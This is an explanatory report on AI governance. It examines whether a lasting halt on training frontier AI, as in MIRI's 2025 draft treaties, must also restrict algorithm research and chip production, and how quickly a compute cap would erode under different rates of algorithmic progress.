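# Whether a lasting halt on AI development must also restrict algorithm research and chip production

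## What does an AI halt limit, and how could it decay?

A halt on AI development, or moratorium, is a binding stop on training more capable general-purpose AI systems, adopted by one country alone or by many through a treaty. Its advocates fear that companies will build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. Nobody can reliably predict how capable a model will be before it exists, so most proposals limit the computing power used to make it, which inspectors can measure.

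A fixed legal limit on computing power will hold back AI development less and less if researchers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power, or if chips become too plentiful to track. For that reason, some advocates, above all the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, would also restrict AI research and control chip production.

### Why proposals regulate computing power

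An AI model is a neural network, a set of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. In training, a program feeds the network large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Inference is the use of the finished model. Training is often the most compute-intensive part of building a model, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress. A halt on training alone would still let people use the models they already have.

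A compute cap is a legal limit on the training compute of any one model. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where one FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip used as a common yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at full speed, so a single H100 would need about three thousand years to complete such a run. Developers therefore use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once, and training still takes weeks or months.

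Data and algorithms also matter, but they are hard to police. Once somebody shares an algorithm, any number of people can use it at once and nobody can recall it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are easier to police. A frontier training run needs thousands of them in a large data centre that uses a conspicuous amount of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the biggest sites now approach a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million US homes. A government can also deny someone chips and count the ones it allows. Chip production depends on only a few firms. As MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement points out, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

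Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic and hardware progress first among the feasibility problems with governing AI through compute.

### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress means better methods or data that let developers reach a given capability with less training compute. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet outperforms it on a range of tests (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

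Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026, explains the standard way to measure this. Draw a curve of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the curve to the left, because each level of capability now costs less, and the size of the shift is the gain in efficiency. Multiplying that gain by the compute a developer actually spends gives effective compute:

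**E = C × A**

Here C is training compute in FLOP, and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, when A equals 1. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, A rises from 1 to 2, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what previously took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A compute cap fixes the largest legal amount of compute, C, but leaves algorithmic efficiency, A, free to grow. If A grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years the best legal model has an effective compute of C × *g*ᵗ, even though the law hasn't changed. Lawmakers can respond by lowering C each year to offset the growth in A, or they can try to stop A from growing by restricting research. The size of *g* is disputed. The usual estimate is about 3, but MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 for recent models catching up with capabilities that others had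 already reached.

Experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggest that A varies with scale, although the formula treats it as constant. They trained small language models of two designs, the older LSTM and the transformer that replaced it, and compared the compute each needed to reach the same performance. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a lower level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level, which took more compute to reach. So A depends partly on C, and a cap that keeps C small may also prevent some of the growth in A.

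C has also become harder to define. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training, the initial bulk training on raw data, accounted for 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on later stages of training and on distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A regulator who counted only the student's own training would miss the compute that went into the teacher. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, also gain capability from compute used while they run (inference), which C doesn't include. A cap has to specify which operations it counts, and even a careful definition may become outdated.

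### Four routes of decay

Better algorithms weaken a halt most directly, because they raise the capability that developers can legally reach under a compute cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), MIRI's detailed treaty proposal, distinguishes steady improvement from sudden jumps. It cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Regulators can see steady improvement eroding a cap and adjust it, but a jump might give them no warning.

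A larger stock of chips, by contrast, makes a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP easier to break without making any new model legal. Some fraction of chips will escape any register, and Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A larger stock also shortens the breakout time, which is how long a party that abandons the halt would need to build the forbidden system. A defector with full data centres could start at once, but Scher and colleagues estimate that it might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments had decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them.

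The third route is more efficient chips, which deliver more operations for each dollar. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart treat this separately from algorithmic efficiency but conclude that both reduce the hardware needed for a given capability over time, so monitoring has to expand or start out broad. The two effects multiply. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year and the price per operation halved, training a model to a fixed capability would cost a sixth as much. This makes chips less useful to regulators, because a smaller and cheaper cluster is harder to find. Methods for spreading one training run across several data centres also make detection harder.

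Finally, somebody might invent a kind of AI that needs little compute. Today's systems all come from deep learning, which depends on training large neural networks at great expense. Scher and colleagues think other approaches would probably need far less compute, and concede that their proposed agreement would not be robust if one of them succeeded. Nobody can estimate how quickly this would weaken a limit, because it depends on an invention that has not happened. A compute cap low enough to cover such systems might also have to cover ordinary computers.

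### Slowing or stopping, for months or for decades

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the halt. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Freezing C cuts that growth to threefold, and perhaps to less if A depends on C. That slowdown might be enough for someone who wants time to write regulations or to let labour markets adjust. But someone who thinks that ASI built with present methods would kill everyone needs growth to end, or at least to end below the dangerous level, and freezing C does not guarantee that. A cap well below today's frontier would add a delay, because algorithms would first have to make up for the lost compute.

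The length of a halt matters just as much. If A triples every year, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in six months and by about 59,000 in ten years. It is doubtful that this rate could persist for a decade under a halt, but even a much lower one would compound into a large increase. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, accordingly distinguish a short-term pause of months to years from a long-term moratorium of years or longer. The later MIRI proposal describes a halt lasting "potentially decades".

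A short halt raises a different problem, overhang, which is unused capacity in chips or ideas that could allow a sudden jump in capability when the halt ends. The blogger Scott Alexander describes this worry in *Pause For Thought*, his Astral Codex Ten review of a 2023 debate about pausing AI. Chips would keep improving during a six-month pause, and every company would then train on the better hardware at once. Progress that would have been gradual would arrive in one step, which seems more dangerous because there would be less chance to find and fix faults in weaker systems first.

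Alexander worries that even a total stop would weaken as training methods became more efficient and laptops became faster. If governments banned every larger machine, a laptop would eventually be enough to train the AI they wanted to prevent. They would then have to ban ever more modest computers or accept that AI was coming. He could still imagine a stop delaying AI by a few decades. When he changed a forecasting tool's assumptions to make computing power very scarce, the most he could delay its predicted date for the singularity was from 2040 to 2070.

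### From a falling ceiling to research limits

The idea of a falling ceiling on training compute dates from at least March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. FLI (2023) explained that this did not imply a ban on all AI research and development, which made sense for such a short pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, declined to sign. In a TIME essay on 29 March, he called instead for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted the ceiling on training compute to fall over the years to compensate for more efficient algorithms, and he wanted governments to "track all GPUs sold" (graphics processing units, the main type of AI chip).

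Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take thirty years or more, so his ceiling on computing power might have had to keep falling for decades. He proposed shutting down the large computer clusters, but his essay did not call for banning algorithm research or limiting how many chips factories could make. He would have offset improvements in algorithms only by lowering the ceiling.

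That November, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which sets one threshold above which states may not develop AI systems and another above which they must regulate developers. Article 3 acknowledges that both thresholds will need to fall as algorithms improve. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) went further and proposed slowing technical progress itself. Because training a superintelligence might one day cost a few thousand dollars or run on consumer hardware, it suggested considering limits on the publication of more efficient training algorithms and, as a separate policy, on advances in hardware. By 2025 MIRI was drafting full agreements that combined a compute cap with restrictions on research and tracking of chips.

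Scher and colleagues explain why a falling ceiling no longer seemed enough. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls to a third each year, so does the size of the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch, and eventually they would have to watch consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is feasible and consider it morally undesirable. A falling ceiling is also weak because regulators can lower it only in response to progress they know about, and a laboratory that has made a secret improvement has a strong incentive to hide it.

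### Two separate questions

One question is whether a lasting halt must restrict research into algorithms. Another is whether it must limit how many chips the world makes, or whether it would be enough to know where the chips are and how they are being used. Research into better chips falls under both questions, because it is research but causes harm through hardware. MIRI puts it with the research restrictions and covers the monitoring of chip production in a different article.

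A lasting halt might need to restrict algorithm research but not chip production, or the reverse. Suppose inspectors could find every AI chip and verify its use. Chip production might then continue without much danger, but better algorithms would keep raising what a legal training run could achieve, so there would still be a case for restricting research. Or suppose that most algorithmic progress depends on ever larger experiments, as the results of Gundlach and colleagues hint it might. A compute cap would then hold back much of that progress without a research ban, but a growing stock of chips would still shorten the time a defector needed to break out.

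## What do the 2025 draft treaties say about research and chips?

In 2025 MIRI helped produce two full draft treaties. Both would restrict research into AI algorithms and into better chips. Neither would stop chip production, but the later one would allow a limit on how many AI chips the world makes each year.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that ASI built with anything like present techniques would cause human extinction. The draft says its writers are not policymakers and calls many of its numbers guesses. The November draft, an appendix to the MIRI report by Scher and colleagues, reuses much of the September wording.

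### The limits on training

Both drafts prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, well under a hundredth the size of the largest runs today. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and let inspectors monitor them, while smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using models of any size that predate the treaty, but could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much compute.

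Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster, running at half its maximum speed, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an illegal training run on unregistered chips would be too slow to be practical. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

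The drafts differ on who would be in charge. The September draft proposes an International Superintelligence Agency under a council of 15 countries, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. The council would decide most matters by majority vote. In the November draft, the council would initially consist of only the United States and China, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues think a smaller council could adapt the agreement more quickly. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections, and inspectors from both countries would have to give written approval for every run above 10²² FLOP. The September rule is more lenient, because a developer could go ahead if the agency neither replied within 30 days nor asked for more time.

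MIRI admits that the thresholds are a gamble, because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train an ASI. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is safe only if the algorithms that exist when the agreement takes effect cannot produce ASI with that much compute. Inspectors would not check runs below 10²² FLOP, so somebody could use methods developed in secret after the agreement began, and MIRI is betting that those methods could not produce ASI in such small runs either. That bet would get worse every year if algorithm research stayed legal. The September commentary on *Article V*, which covers chip clusters, therefore treats the 16-chip limit as plausibly sufficient only in combination with the research bans.

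### Article VIII: restricted research

In both drafts, Article VIII lists five kinds of restricted research. The November version has narrower wording for two of them.

| Subject | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency | Improvements for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capability toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed |
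| Training outside large data centres | Distributed or decentralised methods, and methods optimised for consumer hardware | Distributed methods that would enable ASI development outside monitored facilities, and methods optimised to evade the compute thresholds |
| Other approaches to AI | Research into approaches beyond machine learning | Same |
| Chip manufacturing | Advances in making AI chips or their components | Same |
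| Chip design | Faster or more efficient AI chips | Same |

The September definition of frontier methods covers neural network design, the training algorithm, the selection and generation of data, and ways to divide the work among chips. It excludes anything that leaves a trained model's weights unchanged, such as better prompts. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another page on the book's website, gives three examples of algorithmic progress. FlashAttention speeds up certain calculations by exploiting how AI chips work. Mixture-of-experts is a design in which the model uses only some of its weights for each word. GRPO is a method for fine-tuning, or further training, an existing model. The September wording would restrict research into new methods of any of these kinds.

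A research controls division would classify each restricted research activity as controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to the division for review, and prevent banned research. Neither draft says which of the five categories are controlled and which are banned, so it is unclear from the article whether designing a faster AI chip would be illegal or would only require disclosure. In their notes, Scher and colleagues describe research into more efficient chips as banned, but under the article, the division would decide. The division could also propose new boundaries later. If delay posed a security risk, the director-general of the technical body could change the boundaries immediately for up to thirty days without the council's approval.

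The draft article on banned research would bar governments from assisting, encouraging or sharing it, and specifically mentions funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing. Supplying controlled tools or chips would also be prohibited. Scher and colleagues explain this list with the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each government would be responsible for preventing the part in its own jurisdiction. They suggest that governments begin with funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They cite American secrecy law on nuclear weapons as one precedent.

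### What the November draft leaves legal

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that because nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds lie, preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". Two months later, Scher and colleagues wanted the restrictions to be as narrow as possible.

The November version of Article VIII therefore restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification". Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, remains legal as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The September article has no such limit on its scope, although its training rules allow exemptions for self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The November text would thus explicitly protect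 a team that trains a model to read X-rays. It is less clear what would happen if the team found a training method that also made general-purpose models much cheaper.

The narrower wording may be too loose for MIRI's purpose. Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train, yet the article covers only methods that would "dramatically" reduce the compute required. A 10 percent saving is hardly dramatic, but eleven in succession would cut the compute for a given capability to less than a third. The research controls division could respond by redefining the category. The November draft also adds a whitelist of approved techniques, the only ones allowed in runs above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors who found a new method in the training code for such a run would have evidence of restricted research, but nobody would be checking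 the code for runs below that threshold.

Scher and colleagues write that the agreement may eventually expand to cover approaches beyond machine learning, such as brain-inspired AI or older rule-based methods, if they seem likely to lead to ASI. But Article VIII already lists research into all such approaches as restricted. The two could be reconciled by applying the article's opening limit to every item on the list, which would exclude harmless work on rule-based AI. The division might also classify the work as controlled and only monitor it, but researchers would have to wait for its decision.

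### MIRI's case for restricting research

Scher and colleagues want to limit research as well as compute, because algorithms can still improve under a compute cap. They divide the danger from continued research into steady progress, sudden jumps and new approaches to AI.

Steady algorithmic progress would weaken the 16-chip limit as well as the compute cap. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years to give the same protection. MIRI says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so inspectors would have to monitor home computers soon afterwards.

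A sudden jump in capability might come from a method that makes much better use of fine-tuning or inference. The drafts are particularly vulnerable to this because they leave existing models in circulation. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had publicly released the weights of many of them. A better fine-tuning method could make those models more capable without exceeding the 10²³ FLOP limit on further training, and a better inference method might do so without any training.

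Scher and colleagues think a new approach to AI might require only a few researchers with ordinary hardware, which could make it even harder to contain. The drafts' main protection against this is their limits on research, but a project that small would also be the hardest to find.

Scher and colleagues argue that much better algorithms are possible because people learn from far less data than today's AI models need. This is reasonable evidence that there is room for improvement, but it does not show how soon anyone would find it. The threefold annual rate comes from years in which researchers had more and more compute for experiments, so progress might be slower under a halt. But MIRI's own estimate for recent models that catch up with existing capabilities is much higher. The conference version that Scher and colleagues published in July 2026 keeps all three reasons and the threefold figure.

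Chip research is on the list because it could make inspections less effective. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which makes a data centre easier to hide. New manufacturing methods might let someone produce chips outside the few factories that inspectors can watch.

### Article VI: tracking new chips

Article VI mainly sets up a system for counting AI chips. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory until its owner installed it in a declared cluster. They would monitor the fabrication of the processor and its high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need in large quantities), then testing, packaging and assembly. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

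The September commentary on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website argues that this is feasible because there are so few suppliers. TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips come from versions of its five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Some of the same production lines make smartphone chips, but inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. International inspectors already visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement.

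Under the September rules on trade, members could normally sell AI chips to one another as long as the agency tracked the sale. Chipmaking equipment would need case-by-case approval. The commentary explains that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can make chips for much longer. The authors particularly want to prevent a country from joining the treaty, building up its own chip industry and then withdrawing. Countries outside the treaty would normally receive neither chips nor equipment.

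The most important difference between the two versions of Article VI is that paragraph 7 of the November text allows the coalition to limit total annual chip output. The September version ends at paragraph 6 and has no such provision. Under tracking alone, companies could make any number of chips as long as inspectors knew where they were. Paragraph 7 does not require a limit, and it does not seem central to MIRI's plan. MIRI's May 2026 summary of the article describes monitoring factories and approving sales but leaves out the production limit.

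### Why not stop making chips?

According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, stopping the production of new AI chips would be "simple" because governments would have to watch only a small number of key suppliers. The September draft would still allow production, so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI. Access to chips would also give countries a reason to join. In the September commentary, a total ban is a fallback in case inspectors could not monitor production or prevent smuggling. Even a ban would require some inspections, to confirm that the remaining factories were making only other kinds of chip.

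Scher and colleagues concede that destroying chips and closing the factories would lengthen the breakout time. They do not think the extra time is clearly worth losing all AI chips, because they believe inspectors can track chips and verify their use. For example, the September commentary on *Article VII* suggests that low-bandwidth cables could let a data centre run old models but prevent it from training new ones, because training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. If inspectors could not verify what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

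Their comparison also assumes that algorithms stop improving. If research continued, a defector would need fewer chips each year, so destroying chips would add less breakout time. A ban on chip production would therefore be a poor substitute for limits on research.

MIRI is less sure about chips than about algorithms. Scher and colleagues say that their balance of benefits and drawbacks may not be optimal, and that a country with working data centres might build ASI before others could intervene. They rely on strong verification and on governments willing to act quickly. Paragraph 7 contains a possible compromise, since a limit on annual chip output would slow the growth of the stock that a defector could seize while leaving existing chips in use.

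### The costs that MIRI admits

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and "normally a bad idea". They expect theirs to be somewhat broad within AI, but in announcing the report they say they hope other fields would barely notice. They concede that their legal definition of AI may be too wide and needs refining to exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers. The agreement as a whole would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in AI. It would also impose costs on industry and financial markets, and inspections might expose sensitive information. Scher and colleagues also outline a staged version that begins with less burdensome measures.

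MIRI accepts that setting the compute cap too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table", but considers setting it too high far more dangerous. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. The analogy is persuasive only to someone who already believes that continued AI development would lead to disaster. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* concedes that some researchers would break the bans and carry on illegally, but argues that they would make slower progress without funding or law-abiding colleagues.

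Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a government could abuse centralised data centres and the power to track researchers. They reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because if a private company built an ASI that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. To reduce the risk of abuse under the agreement, they propose shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency. Their reply is weaker if such an ASI is unlikely without a treaty, since the agreement would then create new surveillance powers without averting a greater danger.

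## How quickly would a compute cap alone lose its force?

Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, developers could train an equally capable model within the draft treaties' cap of 10²⁴ FLOP after about four years. If efficiency grew sixtyfold every year, they could do so after just over one year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates across that whole range. The estimates vary so widely partly because researchers have measured different things.

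### From threefold to sixtyfold

The threefold estimate in MIRI's treaty proposal comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gathered more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, which measured how well language models predicted the next word in standard collections of text, and fitted equations to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger models and more data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Their 95 percent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× to 1.8× a year. According to Epoch AI, a recalculation with updated data gave the same central estimate but a much wider interval, from 1.5× to 64× a year.

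Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used a different method in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and got a similar figure of about 3.5×. They compared larger and smaller models from the same family, with the same algorithms, to see how much compute alone lengthened the software tasks a model could complete.

The 2024 study covers only pre-training, and its data end before developers began to sell reasoning models. Aaron Scher of MIRI used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025, sorting them into capability levels by their average score on ten widely used tests. For each level, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and took its slope as the rate of progress. The median across levels was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted more was 57×, rounded to "60×" in the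 title.

The results for single levels ranged from about 2× to 30,000×, and a critic in the comments argued that this spread made the method unreliable. One inefficient model can distort the result for a level. For example, Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the higher levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute, but algorithms had not become ten times better in that week. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another model that the critic considered inefficient. The average fell to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×. The critic agreed that 3× was too low for this kind of progress, and forecast that the compute needed for one particular score would fall about thirteenfold in the following year. Scher's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

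Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed all these estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026 and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". Ho's best guess is now a gain of 10× a year across all stages of training, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. One comparison between two models implies a lower figure, 2× to 5× a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did five years earlier but does much better on a test of general knowledge.

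### Why the estimates differ

Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Frontier progress, which is how much algorithmic advances improve the most capable models, is harder to measure because researchers have to guess how well old methods would have worked at a scale nobody tried.

Catch-up can be faster because followers know the goal is achievable and can learn from the leader's model. DistilBERT, an early product of distillation, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities using 3 percent of the compute. Researchers usually count only the student's compute, so distillation looks like a large efficiency gain. Some studies try to exclude distilled models for this reason. Scher includes them because developers will in practice use existing models to train new ones.

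Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found a similar gap in data on 809 models. Between early 2023 and late 2024, improvements shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score on a broad knowledge test by a factor of 7.5, or a little over threefold a year. But the smallest model from a major developer to reach a fixed low score needed only a fiftieth of the compute that the first had needed. With small developers included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to the amount of compute.

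Better data also count as algorithmic progress, and Ho suspects that they explain most of it. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that changes in design alone could explain such a large difference between two fairly similar models. Developers have also spent billions of dollars on filtering data, generating it with other models and building practice tasks. A research ban that didn't cover data might therefore miss much of the progress.

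Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the baseline. The 2024 estimate implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding improvements from other studies. They trace most of the remainder to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If the baseline is the older LSTM design, algorithms therefore seem to improve whenever developers train larger models, even if nobody invents anything. Researchers find much less progress over the same years when they start from an early transformer. Ho calculates that these results imply an efficiency gain of about 2.2× a year for models of around 10²³ FLOP, but notes that this is an extrapolation from experiments that stopped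 at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Barnett treats the full range, 3× to 60×, as a measure of how fast a compute cap could erode. The upper end probably overstates the danger, because it mostly describes how quickly developers can reproduce existing models with less compute, and the draft treaties would leave those models in use anyway. The treaties are meant to prevent a model more capable than any today, which developers could not distil because no teacher model for it exists. Ho points out that if the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce it with less compute but cannot take developers beyond it. The frontier rate is therefore more relevant to ASI, and the evidence for it is closer to 3× than to 60×, though very uncertain. The faster rates matter more for a government that wants to keep an existing but dangerous capability from spreading more widely.

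### Falling prices are a different measure

A widely quoted figure from September 2026 is easy to confuse with these estimates. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

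The price of running a finished model depends on cheaper chips and companies' profit margins as well as on better algorithms. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75× a year when a capability is new but only 4.7× a year two years later, possibly because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports declines of 5× to 10× a year for frontier models, but only about 3× after adjusting for competition and hardware.

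Prices can even fall because developers use more training compute. They can train a small model for much longer than usual, until it performs as well as a larger one but costs less to run. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), cutting running costs tenfold this way takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute. A compute cap would limit that option.

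Economists also disagree about the price trend. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price of AI services, adjusted for quality, only about halved in a year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models generate much more text for each answer.

### How long the thresholds would last

Let R be the training compute that a dangerous capability needs today, L the legal limit and *g* the yearly improvement in algorithms. After *t* years the requirement has fallen to R ÷ *g*ᵗ. It reaches the limit when

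**t = ln(R ÷ L) ÷ ln(g)**

If R is 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest recent training runs, and L is the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, R has to fall a hundredfold to reach the cap. If R falls by a factor of three each year, that takes ln(100) ÷ ln(3), or about 4.2 years. To get below 10²² FLOP, where the drafts require neither permission nor inspection, R has to fall ten-thousandfold, which takes about 8.4 years.

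An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s can perform about 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ in two years, so a run that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would take it 200 years. But a secret project could run for six months, long enough for about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The compute requirement would then have to fall only 400-fold for the project to succeed, rather than the 10,000-fold needed to finish in a week.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years until a legal, monitored run is enough (10²⁴ FLOP) | Years until a secret six-month run on 16 H100s is enough | Years until a run that needs no permission is enough (10²² FLOP) |
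|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.6 | 8.6 | 13.3 |
| 3× | 4.2 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Inspectors would still have some control in the years covered by the second column, because they would see the code for any run above 10²² FLOP and could refuse to approve it. Regulators could also lower the cap. Both would have much less control once a secret run on 16 chips was enough, because they would first have to find the chips. At 3× a year, that happens little more than a year after the cap stops being sufficient.

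These numbers depend heavily on R, which nobody knows. If the dangerous capability needed 10²⁷ FLOP today instead of 10²⁶, every limit would last 2.1 years longer at 3× a year, but about seven months longer at 60×. If it needed 10²⁵, the limits would fail sooner by the same amounts. The limits also start to weaken before a treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the cap by then to be more capable, "potentially much more", than models trained with the same compute in 2025, when they wrote their proposal. At 10× a year, a two-year negotiation would use up the hundredfold margin.

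All these rates come from years when compute was growing rapidly, and they may not hold under a halt. Progress might slow, or researchers might turn to methods that get more out of small training runs, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests.

### Sudden jumps

The formula assumes steady improvement, but a single invention could use up several years of the margin at once. With a hundredfold margin and improvement of 3× a year, a cap would last 4.2 years. It would last only 2.4 years if someone discovered a method as valuable as the transformer, with its estimated 7.2-fold gain, on the first day of the halt. This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because the average rate of 3× already includes the transformer and other past jumps. But the transformer's gain may have been larger than 7.2-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77 times as efficient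 as the LSTM at 2017 compute levels, and a gain of that size would use up most of the hundredfold margin immediately.

Reasoning models are a more recent example. Ho estimates that the early ones brought a roughly tenfold gain in training efficiency on some science and mathematics tests, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this as comparable to the transformer on at least some benchmarks. Part of the gain comes from extra inference, which a training cap does not count. Scher thinks the cost of this inference hardly matters when assessing catastrophic risks, and cites a study in which AI models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic of Scher's estimate replied that such tasks are still far from catastrophic, and that running a model on the hardest tasks it can do costs a significant amount.

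That disagreement affects how much protection the chip limits would give. Barnett notes that if a model were dangerous only with a very large amount of inference, people might be able to run it that way only in big data centres, which inspectors would already be monitoring. If a modest amount were enough, governments would have to monitor inference too, and a trained model can run on far fewer chips than it took to train.

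A new approach to AI could bring an even larger jump in efficiency. If the dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP with present methods, an approach 100 times as efficient would bring it within the cap, and one 10,000 times as efficient would bring it below the level that requires permission. Barnett considers such a change more speculative than ordinary algorithmic progress, but classifies both as almost impossible to reverse. He sees a spectrum between the two, with inference scaling somewhere along it.

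## Would algorithms keep improving if computing power stopped growing?

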